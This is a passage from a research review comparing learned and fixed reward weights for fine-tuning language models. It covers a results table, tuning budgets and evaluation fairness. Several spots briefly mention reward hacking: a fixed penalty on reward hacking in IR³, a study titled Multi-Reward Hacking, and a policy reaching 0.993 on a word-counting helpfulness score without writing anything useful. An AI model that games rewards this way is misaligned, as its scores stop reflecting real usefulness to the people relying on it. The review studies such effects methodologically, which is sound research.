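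The second row of the table gives results for fixed weights, set to the averages of the weights COVER used over its run, to test whether changing the weights during training helps. COVER followed more instructions than this fixed version (0.714 against 0.676), and Lu and Jiang conclude that the timing of the changes matters. The evidence for this is weak, because the fixed version scored higher on helpfulness and the standard deviations for instructions followed were about 0.02 for both.

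Conciseness is also hard to compare between methods, because it is measured relative to each run's average response length. The Lagrangian method may have failed because it had to meet a conciseness threshold while that average shifted with its own responses.

### Other results in favor of constants

Some studies from earlier sections also found that fixed weights worked as well as learned ones or better. In *IR³*, a fixed penalty on reward hacking did about as well as a cap enforced by a multiplier. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 beat a multiplier in one of the two mathematics tests, though standardizing the combined reward distorts a multiplier's effect.

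The constant penalty that Pandit and colleagues used also did better than a learned multiplier, but it applies only when average harm exceeds the limit, so it is not a fixed weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues likewise exclude penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed weights.

### How fair the comparisons are

The table lists the main comparisons between learned and fixed weights.

| Study | Model | Rewards | Tuning of fixed weights | Measure of quality | Result |
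|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | GPT-2 | METEOR and intent | Best of ten runs | Six other text metrics | Learned weights better |
| Dai and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | Helpfulness and harm | Seven weights | GPT-4's comparisons | Learned weights better |
| Girgis and colleagues, driving | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | Three safety rules and driving quality | Two sets of weights | Overall driving score | Learned weights much better |
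| Lu and Jiang, mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, clarity and conciseness | Equal weights only | The same rewards on test problems | Depends on the model and algorithm |
| Lu and Jiang, instructions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instructions, helpfulness and conciseness | Four sets of weights | The same rewards on test prompts | Fixed sum better balanced than the Lagrangian method |
| *Multi-Reward Hacking* | Qwen3-4B | Correctness and negative answers | Two sets of weights | Problems solved | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 much better than a multiplier |

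A fair comparison of learned and fixed weights depends far more on giving both the same number of tuning runs than on matching the compute per run. In Ramirez and colleagues' two timing tests, the learned multiplier added just 5.2 and 1.6 percent to the training time. Only Moskovitz and colleagues clearly matched the number of tuning runs.

The dialogue experiment used the same evaluation score to set the constrained methods' thresholds and to judge the final policies. This favors the constrained methods only if the fixed weights had less access to the score, and a large advantage is unlikely because the fixed weights had ten tuning runs. But the study cannot show how either method would perform if a developer had no such score. Half of the score also came from word-overlap metrics similar to METEOR, which was one of the training rewards.

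The other evaluators vary in how closely they match the training rewards. An exact check of a mathematical answer is hard to exploit, so using it for both training and testing does little harm. But the helpfulness score on IFEval only counts words, so a policy can reach 0.993 on it without writing anything useful.

Results from single runs need particular caution. In Lu and Jiang's main comparison, COVER's accuracy on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 0.04 from its peak. In their repeated runs on that model, the average fall was at least 0.10 at every target they tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, the final accuracy of the fixed sum averaged 0.30 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.21, so one lucky or unlucky run could have reversed a comparison.

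*When Rewards Disagree* (2026) describes a design that avoids several of these problems. It compares GRAB, a reward-weighting method for video reasoning, with a learned weight on response length. Both start from the same checkpoint and use the same data, rewards, learning rate and number of steps. The researchers also adjusted the length target until the two models' outputs differed in length by only a few percent, so that accuracy was the only remaining difference. Matching lengths in the same way when comparing learned and fixed weights would show whether the more accurate model had found a better policy or was just writing longer answers. This matching takes extra runs, which should count toward the tuning budget of whichever method needs them.
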